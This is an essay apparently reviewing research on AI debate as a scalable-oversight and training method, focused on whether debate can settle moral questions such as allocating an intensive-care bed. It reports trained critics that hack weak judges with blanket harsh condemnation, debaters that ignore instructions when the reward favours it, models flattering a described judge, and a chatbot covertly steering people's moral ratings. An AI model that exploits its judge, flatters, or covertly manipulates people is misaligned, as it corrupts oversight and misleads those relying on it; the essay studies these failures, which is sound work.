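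### A weaker judge and disobedient debaters

To test a much weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited it to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The judge's MCC held up worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the solver could also reply to the critic, although the reply had made no difference with the normal judge. When the solver could reply, training with the weakened judge produced almost the same solver accuracy as training with the normal judge and a critic but no reply.

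This gives some support to Elasky and colleagues' suggestion that rebuttals might be useful in training. The debates were not very good, though. Critics often made false claims about the solutions, and without a reply from the solver, the judge was easily swayed.

In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. During training, it learned to ignore the instruction and became about as accurate as a normal solver. They also instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because agreeing lowered its reward. A developer who tells two moral debaters to argue in good faith should likewise expect training to weaken the effect of that instruction if the judge rewards something else.

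Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the critic's dishonesty is less of a problem than it seems because developers discard the critic after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The aim is for the solver to learn to give correct answers, and on mathematics researchers can check this against the answer key.

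In one further experiment, the researchers froze the solver and trained critics with rewards based on the correct verdicts. A critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but a critic that had to persuade the judge of the right verdict improved only slowly. So a critic can have the advantage over the judge that Elasky and colleagues thought debate needs and still struggle to persuade the judge.

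### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed and criticised solutions to competition problems, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged them. The solver's accuracy rose under every method. Debate did better than training on the judge's verdict alone and worse than training on the answer key, as the researchers had hoped. The methods were hard to tell apart when the judge was as strong as the debaters.

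Meanwhile, in the longer version of the debate, the judge's agreement with the answer key fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the weak judge accepted its criticism. The researchers blame the rules of the game, which didn't reward the critic for honesty and always let it speak last.

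The solver could still improve because the training compares its solutions with one another. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge initially accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, so it is right 88% of the time. After the critic learns to pressure the judge into rejecting solutions, the judge accepts only 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones, so it is right only 35% of the time. But a correct solution is still four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so the solver still does better by being correct.

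A judge's accuracy is therefore an imperfect guide to whether training on its verdicts works. The judge's decline still matters, because the training signal disappears if the judge eventually rejects everything. The experiment was also small, with solver-accuracy figures from only one run per method. The researchers say they were partly aiming for a positive result and worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model had already nearly mastered these problems, and that Wells's team probably limited the length of the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement.

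It is unclear how much of the benefit depends on training the critic. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* without training any models. Like Khan's team, they had models write many drafts and selected the ones the judge favoured. On programming tasks, selecting solutions this way without a critic made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the critic's strongest objections brought no significant further gain.

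Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where critics that did not train alongside the solver worked no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible, because picking the best of 20 drafts gives a solver much less chance to learn to exploit a fixed critic than a long training run does. Gould and colleagues also suggest that a stronger critic might help only once the solver has begun to exploit the ordinary one. Their main comparisons used only 28 questions.

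The judges in all these training experiments were models, but people can be swayed too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that persuasive styling moved the verdicts of 369 human judges about 8.6 points towards whichever side used it, right or wrong. They instructed models to use these styles, so the study doesn't show that debaters would learn them in training. But a developer who used such verdicts as rewards would reward the styles. Carro and colleagues say that preventing debaters from exploiting judges is an open challenge.

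### Training without a way to check it

The table shows where each study's reward came from and what its answer key did.

| Study | Source of the debaters' reward | Use of the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan | Judge's scores for the two answers | Trained the judge and scored its verdicts |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Judge's confidence | Supplied the right and wrong answers and scored the judge's verdicts |
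| Kenton and colleagues | Judge's votes | Scored solutions and verdicts, and served as the reward in comparison runs |
| Wells and colleagues | Judge's verdict | Scored solutions and verdicts, and served as the reward in a comparison run |
| Gould and colleagues | Judge's probability, used to select drafts | Scored the selected solutions |

A developer could use most of these methods on moral questions. She could collect thousands of cases like the dispute over the intensive-care bed, then have one copy of a model recommend a patient and a second copy criticise the recommendation. Doctors would be too slow to judge every debate, but she could fine-tune a judge model on a sample of their verdicts, as Arnesen's team did with verdicts from human judges. The debating model's reward would then rise as it learned to win.

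She would not know what the rise in reward meant. The model might have learned to notice considerations that doctors overlook, or it might have learned which phrases make doctors stop thinking. Kenton's team could use the answer key for the mathematics questions to see that accuracy was falling while the reward rose, but she would have only the reward for the hospital cases. She also couldn't tell when to stop training or whether a word limit had helped. If the critic won every debate, she might suspect that it was exploiting the judge, but every recommendation might in fact be flawed.

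Kenton and colleagues say that debate training might behave differently on some tasks, including value judgements. They expect a model judge to have much more trouble telling a persuasive argument from a sound one when there is no objective truth. We therefore can't assume that their result on mathematics carries over to value judgements, even though the same training procedure could be used.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model, not involved in the training, as a stand-in for the truth on tasks without an answer key. This could expose tricks that work only on the weaker judge, much as testing with GPT-4o showed the narrow appeal of Arnesen's consultants. A stronger model is a reasonable substitute in mathematics because its answers are more often correct and people can test that, but nobody can test whether it is more often right about the two patients. If both judges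 favoured the younger patient for the same bad reason, their agreement would hide the problem.

The developer could also mix in questions with known answers and check how the judge does on them, an option Wells and colleagues mention in passing. For example, the developer could include mathematics problems among the hospital cases and stop the training if the judge began accepting wrong solutions. This might catch general tricks. In Kenton's experiments, skill at winning over the judge carried over to new problems more readily than mathematical skill did, perhaps because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next. But the check would miss a weakness that appears only on moral questions. If most of the doctors already favoured younger patients, a model could learn to recommend the younger one every time without changing the judge's record on mathematics.

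## Debates on moral questions themselves

Few researchers have held AI debates on moral questions. The most direct attempt is the 2025 study by Carro, Mester and colleagues, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They had no answer key, so they could not measure whether the judge was right and instead studied how the debaters behaved and who won. Both the debaters and the judge were models.

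Earlier experiments counted a debater as lying when it defended the answer marked wrong. Carro and colleagues object that a liar must also believe that what she says is false, and a debater assigned the wrong answer may sincerely think it is right. They therefore define lying by the debater's belief. This lets them measure lying on moral questions, which have no marked answer, because a model can still argue against its own view. Philosophers disagree about the definition, and one of the two papers the team cites for it is titled *Objective falsity is essential to lying*.

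### From 300 questions to 145

The researchers collected 300 questions, 200 of them from MoralChoice, a set of short scenarios with two possible actions. Another 50 were dilemmas from MoCa, which draws on cognitive science papers, and the other 50 came from BeRDS, a set of contentious opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

The researchers asked OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for their own views on each question, requiring a clear stance in at most 50 words. Each model answered five times, and the researchers took its most common answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every question on which any model's stance changed, leaving 145.

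They also measured how much each model's answers varied when it answered the same question six times, using entropy:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the six answers that took stance i. The value is 0 when all six answers take the same stance and 0.45 when one differs. The models' averages ranged from 0.011 to 0.021, equivalent to one differing answer on about one question in 43 for the most consistent model and one in 22 for the least consistent.

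The models were very consistent, but consistency isn't quite the same as belief. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, whose work the team cites, include accuracy among their criteria for saying a model believes something, and nobody can check accuracy here. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their method is relatively weak.

The filtering also left some questions that are hardly dilemmas, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to free a defendant, or whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have. The four models seem to have agreed on many of the remaining questions. For example, when obeying the law conflicted with keeping a promise, they consistently chose the law. Using questions on which models have firm and similar views makes it easier to measure belief, but harder to interpret the later results.

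### Choosing the judge's side

Before each consultancy and some of the debates, the researchers asked a model which side it wanted to defend. The prompt told the model that its goal was to convince the judge, and included a description of the judge that the researchers wrote to conflict with the model's prior belief. In their example, the model put duty above retribution, and the prompt described the judge as vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice.

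The models frequently switched to the side the judge would favour when the prompt described the judge, but rarely abandoned their earlier stance when it didn't. The difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where nobody would argue against them, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

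Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. But the models had been told to win, so the result mainly shows that they predicted agreement would be persuasive. If agreement does persuade, debate training would reward the same strategy. In the hospital dispute, a model with access to the doctor's view that age should count could choose to defend the younger patient, and she would hear a skilled case for the opinion she already held. The opponent would argue the other side, but that helps her only if she is open to it.

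The actual judge in these sessions was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model than the debaters. It had no such personality, and the researchers instructed it to be objective, so the debaters were writing for a different judge from the one that decided.

### Speaking second

Each side had three turns of about 200 words. Some debates were simultaneous, with both sides writing at once, as in Khan's experiments. The others were sequential, so the second speaker read the first speaker's statement before replying and had the last word.

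The four models make six pairs. In the simultaneous debates, each pair debated every question twice, switching sides, and the judge read each debate twice with the order swapped, which gave 24 verdicts per question. The judge read each sequential debate only once, because the second speaker's statements respond to the first's and the order can't be swapped, which gave 12 verdicts per question.

The second speaker won significantly more than half of the sequential debates in every pairing but one of the six, o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Carro and colleagues attribute this advantage to the second speaker's extra chance to attack and unanswered final statement. Their explanation is plausible, and Wells and colleagues had similar trouble with a critic that always spoke last.

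The design may exaggerate the effect, however. The first speaker chose its side and the second had to take the other. The researchers then reran the debate with the models' roles swapped. If both models chose the side that the described judge seemed to favour, the side they had originally endorsed spoke second both times. The second speaker may have won partly because the real judge, like the models, preferred that side. Assigning the sides at random would remove this problem.

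### Arguing for one's own belief

To see whether sincerity helps, the researchers gave each model two Elo ratings, one for defending its prior belief and one for arguing against it. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their beliefs, in both kinds of debate. Consultants also won more often when they argued for what they believed, whether they had chosen that side or the researchers had assigned it.

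Overall skill made a large difference too. In simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of 111, compared with 13 for Claude Sonnet 4, −35 for GPT-4o and −88 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and o3 beat Gemini 80% of the time. But the advantage of sincerity did not grow steadily with skill. In the sequential debates, it was small for o3, the strongest debater, and also for Gemini, one of the two weakest. Khan's team, by contrast, had found that better debaters gained more from defending the correct answer.

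The researchers then asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare pairs of individual arguments. Each pair came from the same model on the same question, with one argument for that model's belief and one against it, and GPT-5-chat wasn't told which was which. It tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as more relevant, clearer and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each), even though those positions lost more often. These arguments were also slightly more aggressive.

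Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with human liars, who have to work harder and may produce more elaborate stories, but they caution that this may not apply to AI systems.

### Whether this shows that lying is harder

Carro and colleagues conclude that their results support the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. I don't think the results show this.

The claim is about refutation, but sincere consultants also won more often. They had no opponent, so refutation can't explain their advantage.

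Another, simpler explanation is that the judge and the debaters may have shared moral preferences. AI companies train their models in similar ways, so a model that thinks a trainer shouldn't lie about his certifications will probably face a judge who agrees. The sincere debater would then be defending the judge's opinion and would win more often even if sincerity made no difference to its arguments.

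The judge's verdicts suggest that it had firm preferences. The researchers counted how often it chose the same stance when different debaters argued the same question. Both stances got equal numbers of consultants and simultaneous debaters, so a judge swayed only by the speaker's skill would have split its verdicts about evenly. The last column of the table shows how consistent a judge choosing at random would appear, calculated from the number of verdicts.

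| Format | Verdicts per question | Same stance chosen | Expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

Carro and colleagues themselves infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. They don't connect this to the advantage of sincerity, but the arithmetic is easy. Suppose all four debaters hold the same view on each question, so that every debate has one sincere and one insincere side. Let k be how often the judge picks its favoured stance, and m the share of questions on which that stance is also the debaters' belief. Then:

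sincere side's win rate = m × k + (1 − m) × (1 − k)

If k is 84.5% and m is 80%, the sincere side wins about 71% of debates, which is a gap of about 150 points under the Elo formula. The calculation does not depend on sincerity, and if m were 50%, there would be no gap. The study doesn't report m, because the researchers never asked the judge for its own view before the debates.

The ratings of individual arguments fit this explanation fairly well. If insincere arguments were clearer and better supported but still lost, the judge was probably deciding on something other than their quality. However, GPT-5-chat's ratings could be wrong, and they may reflect its own biases.

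Carro and colleagues also propose improving the verdicts used in training by telling human judges that debaters are more persuasive when sincere. This seems premature, because a judge who learned that insincere arguments tend to be clearer and better supported might start to distrust good arguments.

Even if debaters did win more often when arguing for what they believe, this would have limited value on moral questions. It would make the judge's verdict better evidence of the debaters' beliefs, but if the models were wrong about whether age should count, it would help the wrong side win.

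### A control for shared preferences

The researchers could ask the judge each question several times before any debate, as they did with the debaters, and then look at the questions on which the judge disagreed with the debaters. If the sincere side still won more often on those questions, shared preferences couldn't be the reason.

A better control would keep the stance fixed and change who believes it. Suppose model A believes that age should count and model B believes that it shouldn't. Each defends "yes" and then "no" against the same opponent, before the same judge. If w is a model's win rate, then:

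sincerity effect = [w_A(yes) − w_B(yes)] − [w_A(no) − w_B(no)]

If the judge merely prefers "yes", both models might win 70% of the time arguing "yes" and 40% arguing "no", and the effect is zero. If A is simply the better debater, it might win 75% and 45% while B wins 65% and 35%, and the effect is again zero. But if A wins 75% arguing "yes" and 35% arguing "no", while B wins 65% and 45%, each model does better than its rival on the side it believes, and the effect is 20 points.

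This control needs questions on which the models disagree, and there may be few of those among the 145. It also wouldn't separate the effect of sincerity from that of familiarity, since a model may have read more good arguments for the view it holds. But it would rule out the most obvious alternative explanation without requiring an answer key.

### Discussion without a judge

Researchers also use the word "debate" for discussions in which several models try to agree on an answer. The models have no assigned sides, no judge and no reward for winning, and any of them can change its answer. In Carro's debates, by contrast, the prompt forbade the debaters to concede.

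Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, studied such discussions on 1,000 everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and commenters say who was at fault. There are five possible verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other person is, both are, nobody is, or the story needs more information. The researchers chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most, out of 3,272 from early 2025.

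GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed the dilemmas in pairs. In the parallel format, both models gave a verdict independently and, if they disagreed, read each other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. The table shows the results as percentages of dilemmas. It omits two of the paper's figures for Claude and Gemini, 53.0% for agreeing at once and 38.5% for agreeing later. Together with the 11.5% of dilemmas on which they never agreed, these add up to 103%, so at least one of the two must be wrong.

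| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1 | 24.5 | 9.4 | Claude 28.2, GPT 3.1 |
| Claude and Gemini | unclear | unclear | 11.5 | Claude 34.1, Gemini 33.3 |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6 | 29.0 | 17.4 | GPT 0.6, Gemini 41.2 |

GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict, so when it reached agreement after a dispute, the other model had usually changed its own. GPT-4.1 behaved very differently in the sequential format, where the second model sees the first one's verdict before answering. The pair agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, but only 40% when GPT-4.1 did.

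The researchers fitted a statistical model to separate two habits: inertia, which is sticking to one's own last verdict, and conformity, which is following the verdicts of others. For each possible verdict, the model adds up a score:

score = general preference + pull of the dilemma + inertia + conformity

Seeing another model give a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving that verdict by 9.2. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, or almost no effect, for Claude. If GPT-4.1 on its own had a 30% chance of blaming the poster, seeing another model do so would raise that chance to about 80%.

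Gemini's verdicts also depended on the format, even before it had seen anyone else's. Its verdict was "not at fault" in about 27% of cases when it answered alone, but its first verdict was "not at fault" in about 51% when the prompt told it that it was in a debate. The two verdicts matched on only about 54% of dilemmas.

Agreement among models is weak evidence about who was at fault, since the order of speaking could change the outcome. The first speaker often had the advantage in these discussions because the next model followed it, whereas the second speaker had the advantage in the judged debates because it could attack last. An experimenter who wanted moral verdicts from either method would have to vary the order and check that the answer stayed the same.

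When the models reached agreement after a dispute, the values they appealed to also became more alike. Claude and Gemini often appealed to personal autonomy, as GPT-4.1 had, after changing their verdicts. GPT-4.1's arguments may have persuaded them, but a model that changed its verdict for some other reason might also adopt the arguments given for the new one.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also told the models to focus on convincing each other, which brings the discussion closer to a debate. Final disagreement rose from 9.4% to 18.4% for Claude and GPT, and rose less for the other pairs. The researchers ran each experiment once and used models without step-by-step reasoning, so the numbers may well differ for newer systems.

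A smaller exercise resembles the dispute over the intensive-care bed. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes ADEPT, a system in which AI personas debate a policy and then vote on it. Six personas considered four policies for allocating a hospital's scarce ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a second run, a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist.

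Both panels voted 4–2 for the same policy, which ranks patients by their chance of survival and breaks ties with a weighted lottery. But of the four personas who sat on both panels, only the disability-rights advocate voted the same way each time. The intensive-care nurse changed sides after the legal adviser warned about the consequences of withdrawing a ventilator. Each panel was run only once, so it is hard to know how much of this was due to the new members and how much to chance. Some personas cited studies that don't exist, which an opponent trying to win might have pointed out.

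### Reasons and people's moral verdicts

Debate can help a human judge on a moral question only if arguments can change her mind. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) tested this without AI in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*. People chose between two options in a moral dilemma. They then read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and chose again.

Most people kept their original decision whichever reasons they read. Those who saw only opposing reasons changed their decision more often than those who saw only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. The first decision predicted the final one much better than the reasons did. People also rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably, however they said they had made it.

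The condition with reasons for both options is the closest to a debate, although it included no replies. If moral debates work the same way, most verdicts will repeat what the judge thought beforehand, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's seem to have done. That needn't be a fault, because a judge whose first answer was right should keep it, but it would make the verdict poor evidence of which side argued better.

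Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) reached a more hopeful result using a scenario about incest between consenting adult siblings, which people tend to condemn strongly even when they can't say why. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was more persuasive, but only when participants had extra time to think. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) covers two attempts to replicate the experiment with Czech students.

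These two results are compatible, because people may seldom change their minds after reading a list of reasons but still respond to a good argument when they have time to consider it. Teaching may have a similar effect. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) report in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* that studying philosophy changed people's views on issues such as abortion and eating meat. They attribute the change to weaker reliance on intuition.

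Other evidence is less encouraging. Rehren (2020) studied how stable moral judgements are over time and found that it was hard to explain people's changes of mind by the reasons they had considered. Research is mixed on whether reflection leads people to favour the greater good over strict moral rules. According to *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, time pressure made judgements favouring the greater good less common in some studies, made them more common in others, and had no effect in the rest.

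An experimenter who asks people to judge moral debates should give them time. Liu and colleagues did something like this in their study of persuasive styling, where judges had to wait a minimum time on each turn before reading the next. The experimenter should also record each judge's opinion beforehand, since it is likely to predict the verdict better than anything the debaters write.

### People as judges

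A short literature search in October 2026 found no experiment in which people judged two AI systems debating a moral question. The search was too limited to show that none exists.

The closest experiments with human judges used factual questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the later study by Carro's team, used technical topics, and Rahman's team used claims about COVID-19. Liu and colleagues asked people which of two sides had accused the real culprit in a story, and paid them an extra 50 cents for a correct answer. Researchers could not pay that bonus in a debate about whether age should count, because they would have no known answer to check people's judgments against.

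Other researchers have studied how AI systems influence people's moral views when no opponent argues the other side. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot discussed an immoral act with each participant for about five minutes. Participants had rated the act from 1 to 9 beforehand. The chatbot was instructed to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5, without telling the participant. If the rating was 5, the direction was random.

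The conversations had lasting effects. This seems to conflict with Stanley's finding, but a chatbot that responds to a person's own reasoning may be more persuasive than a fixed list of reasons. The chatbot's instructions also show why a change of mind is little evidence that a person has moved closer to the truth. If two people rated the same act 3 and 7, the chatbot would push them in opposite directions, and both would move closer to the truth only if the correct rating lay between theirs.

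People can be influenced by an AI system's moral choices even when they don't regard it as an authority. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants compared their moral decisions with those of a group or an AI model. Some said afterwards that AI lacked empathy and was not yet good enough to trust on such questions. Participants who had dealt with a reasoning model nevertheless tried to take a more rational approach. A human judge might likewise adopt AI debaters' style of argument while doubting that they understand the question.

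## What could make a moral verdict correct, and what debate theory assumes

Suppose the doctor reads a debate about the two patients and gives the intensive-care bed to the 35-year-old. To know whether the debate helped her, we need some idea of what would make that decision right. Philosophers disagree about this, and each of their main answers implies a different test for debate. The mathematical theory of debate avoids the disagreement by treating the judge's own small judgements as correct.

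### What a right answer would be

There may be a moral truth that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as moral realists believe. On this view, either age should count or it shouldn't, and every doctor could be wrong about it. A debate would then work if it made judges more likely to choose the true answer. But people may start far from the truth and stay there however carefully they think. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments that use the evolutionary origins of our values to cast doubt on them. If people favour the young because ancestors who did so left more descendants, they would favour the young whether or not it was right. A debater defending the 35-year-old could win by appealing to that preference.

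Another possibility is that the right answer is the one the doctor would reach in reflective equilibrium, a term the philosopher John Rawls made famous. She revises her principles to fit her judgements about particular cases, and her judgements to fit her principles, until the two agree. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell use a version of this idea to define what it means for an AI system to be aligned with human values. The right answer is the one a person would give if someone pointed out her biases in a way that helped her avoid them, gave her all the knowledge in the world, and let her think for as long as she liked. They set aside what is good in some "objective and universal sense" because, whether or not it exists, it is not yet available as a target for training.

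On this account, a debate works if it moves the doctor towards the answer she would give after all that reflection. Only views she would drop on reflection count as errors, such as a prejudice she hadn't noticed. But Irving and Askell doubt that such an answer is well defined for real people, whose moral judgements come from a messy combination of brain areas, with reasoning playing only a limited part. The doctor's final answer might depend on which argument she heard first.

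They also expect people and cultures to still disagree in reflective equilibrium, so two doctors could choose different patients and both be right. When an answer depends on such a disagreement, they would have an AI system choose something acceptable to everyone or leave the matter to further human deliberation. They believe such a safe fallback usually exists, but the hospital doesn't have one, because leaving the bed empty is worse than giving it to either patient.

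Finally, there may be no fact about who should get the bed beyond what a fair procedure decides. People already judge lotteries this way, by whether the draw was fair and not by whether the correct ticket won. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a related proposal that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. On this account, a debate would work if patients, families and staff could accept it as a fair way to decide, and there would be no further question of whether the judge was accurate. Their conditions might include equally able debaters and a judge with no connection to either patient.

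The procedural account doesn't escape moral disagreement, though, because people can have the same disagreement about the debate's rules. One relative might say the debate is fair only if the judge doesn't know the patients' ages. Another might reply that hiding their ages hides the most important fact.

### Why forecasters are easier to check

Irving and Askell suggest searching for good judges, or "superjudges", much as the psychologist Philip Tetlock searched for good forecasters. His Good Judgment Project identified amateurs who predicted world events much better than their peers and many professionals, and who stayed accurate for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters, and the effect was still visible one or two years later.

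Tetlock could rank forecasters by checking whether the events they predicted happened. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008) that morality offers no independent check of this kind. Any method of finding out who is right about a disputed moral question is likely to be as disputed as the question itself.

Michael Cholbi describes a related difficulty in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007). People who need a moral expert don't know enough to recognise one or to tell whether the expert's advice is correct. An experimenter who wants judges with good moral sense faces the same problem, because she has to rely on her own moral sense to choose them.

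An experimenter could screen judges using moral questions that almost everyone agrees on, such as whether torturing people for fun is wrong. This would remove very bad judges, but nearly everyone would pass, so it couldn't show which of two decent doctors has the better view about age.

A better reply to Cholbi is that recognising a good argument is easier than producing one. The doctor may never have thought about how a rule based on remaining years would treat disabled patients, but she can see the point when someone makes it. So she can learn from an adviser without being the adviser's equal. Debate depends on the same difference between recognising arguments and producing them. However, she recognises the point using moral judgements she already has, so her approval can't show that those judgements are right.

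One could also reply that forecasting has no fully independent check either. People confirm that it rained by looking, and they can only test their eyesight with more observations. Mathematicians check proofs by reading other proofs. This is a fair point, and it suggests that the special problem with morality is how much people disagree about it. People who disagree about a weather forecast nearly always agree afterwards on what the weather was.

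How much the missing check matters depends on what makes a moral answer right. It matters most if there is an independent truth, because then even careful, unanimous judges could be wrong with no sign of it. If the right answer is the one a person would give after full reflection, then giving that person more time and information provides a partial check. Irving and Askell propose testing judges by comparing their verdicts with those of people who had longer to think. They add that experimenters would still need a source of truth at some stage to find out whether such tests pick good judges.

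### A judge who is right by assumption

The formal case for debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fixed procedure, H, that reads the question and the debate and outputs 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". H must be fast, which in this theory means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Alice can win if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until H outputs 1:

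∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question and the x's are the statements in order. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The theorem covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. For each of these problems, there is a fast judge H with which perfect debaters reach the right answer. As far as anyone knows, that judge could answer only much easier questions without the debaters.

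Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six:

1. Alice has to say how the seven are divided. She says there are four from 1 to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16.
2. Bob challenges the second half, which contains only 11 and 13. Alice says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16.
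3. Bob challenges 13 to 16. Alice says there is one in 13 and 14, and one in 15 and 16.
4. Bob challenges 15 and 16. Alice says that 15 is prime.
5. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

The judge added a few numbers and tested one of them. A debate over the number of primes up to a million would take about 20 challenges, and the judge would still test only one number.

The judge's final check is reliable here because "prime" has a definition and H applies it correctly. Irving and colleagues started with a problem whose answers were already fixed and chose a judge to suit it. The hospital would have to start with a doctor instead, and it can't choose an H that is right about age. Perfect debaters would then lead her to whatever answer her own small judgements support. That answer may be right, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

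In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) made the theory more realistic by limiting the honest debater's computing power. They also treated human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers any question without anyone examining how it does so. In one version, Alice writes out all her reasoning, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and a person checks only that step. They proved that a small, fixed number of human judgements is enough to verify any conclusion people could verify by very extensive reflection. For example, people could supervise a contract-drafting model by reading a few sentences of each contract, however long it was.

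Human raters don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow the oracle to be uncertain. In their example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude clearly flawed ones. Alice says there is a 75% chance that a person would call one study flawed. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them call it flawed. Alice therefore has to predict the raters' judgments correctly, whether or not the study is flawed.

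This is reasonable for caffeine studies, because trained raters are probably good at spotting flaws. In the hospital case, if 60% of doctors think age should count, the debater who says "60%" would be correct. That comes close to settling the matter by a poll. Some people would accept a poll as a fair procedure, but someone who believes in an independent moral truth would not accept it as a test of who is right.

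### What debate can change in the judge

Debate can still improve a doctor's moral views. Suppose she believes that patients with more years left should come first, and also that nobody should lose the bed because of a disability. A debater points out that some disabilities shorten life, so acting on the first belief would sometimes violate the second. She hadn't noticed the conflict, and now she has to revise at least one of the two beliefs. Reflective equilibrium describes this kind of progress.

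Another doctor might believe that patients with more years left should come first and also that disabled lives are worth less. The same argument would reveal no conflict in her beliefs. A debater could look for another of her beliefs that clashes with these, but there may not be one. Debate can extend a judge's moral judgement to cases she hasn't considered, and it can correct one of her beliefs by appealing to others she holds more firmly. But it can't correct starting points that all agree with one another, so if there is an independent moral truth, this doctor may stay wrong.

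The reflective equilibrium account fits the theory better, though not exactly. The theorem about extensive reflection seems to provide what Irving and Askell wanted, the result of long thought with little effort. But in the theory, reflection means putting many questions to an oracle whose answers don't depend on the argument so far, whereas a real person's small judgements change as she reflects. The doctor might begin by judging that remaining years obviously matter and, after a week of thinking about disability, judge that they don't. Checking the same step of her reasoning on the first day and the seventh would then give different results.

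Irving and colleagues noted a related problem. A debate follows one line of argument, while many judgements require weighing several considerations together. They suggested that a debater could summarise the overall balance and let the opponent challenge any part of it. This works perfectly when the considerations combine in a simple way, such as addition, but they weren't sure it works in general. The doctor may care about years of life, equal respect, and which patient arrived first. She has no formula for adding these up, so checking her view on each one wouldn't settle how they combine.

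The way a debater divides up a question can also mislead the judge. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe this in *Writeup*, a report on experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019. The debaters argued over tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Dishonest debaters often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true but led to a wrong answer. In the dispute over the bed, a debater could ask only how many years each choice would save. Every claim that followed might be accurate, and the judge could miss that the important decision was to count only years.

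### A judge who is wrong 5% of the time

Real judges also make mistakes by their own standards, and the effect depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose the doctor gets 5% of small judgements wrong, meaning she would take them back after enough thought.

If a doctor is wrong 5% of the time and her mistakes are random, she is equally likely to be wrong on any question, so a dishonest debater gains nothing by choosing the question. A majority vote among several doctors would also remove many of these mistakes.

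If her mistakes are systematic, she is right about 95% of questions and wrong about the other 5% every time. A randomly chosen question still produces an error 5% of the time, but now a debater can look for the bad ones. Suppose Alice presents a correct argument with 20 steps. Bob, who wants to defeat it, can have the doctor check whichever step he likes, and he wins if she misjudges even one. If the errors are spread randomly over the questions, the chance that at least one of n steps contains an error is:

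1 − 0.95ⁿ

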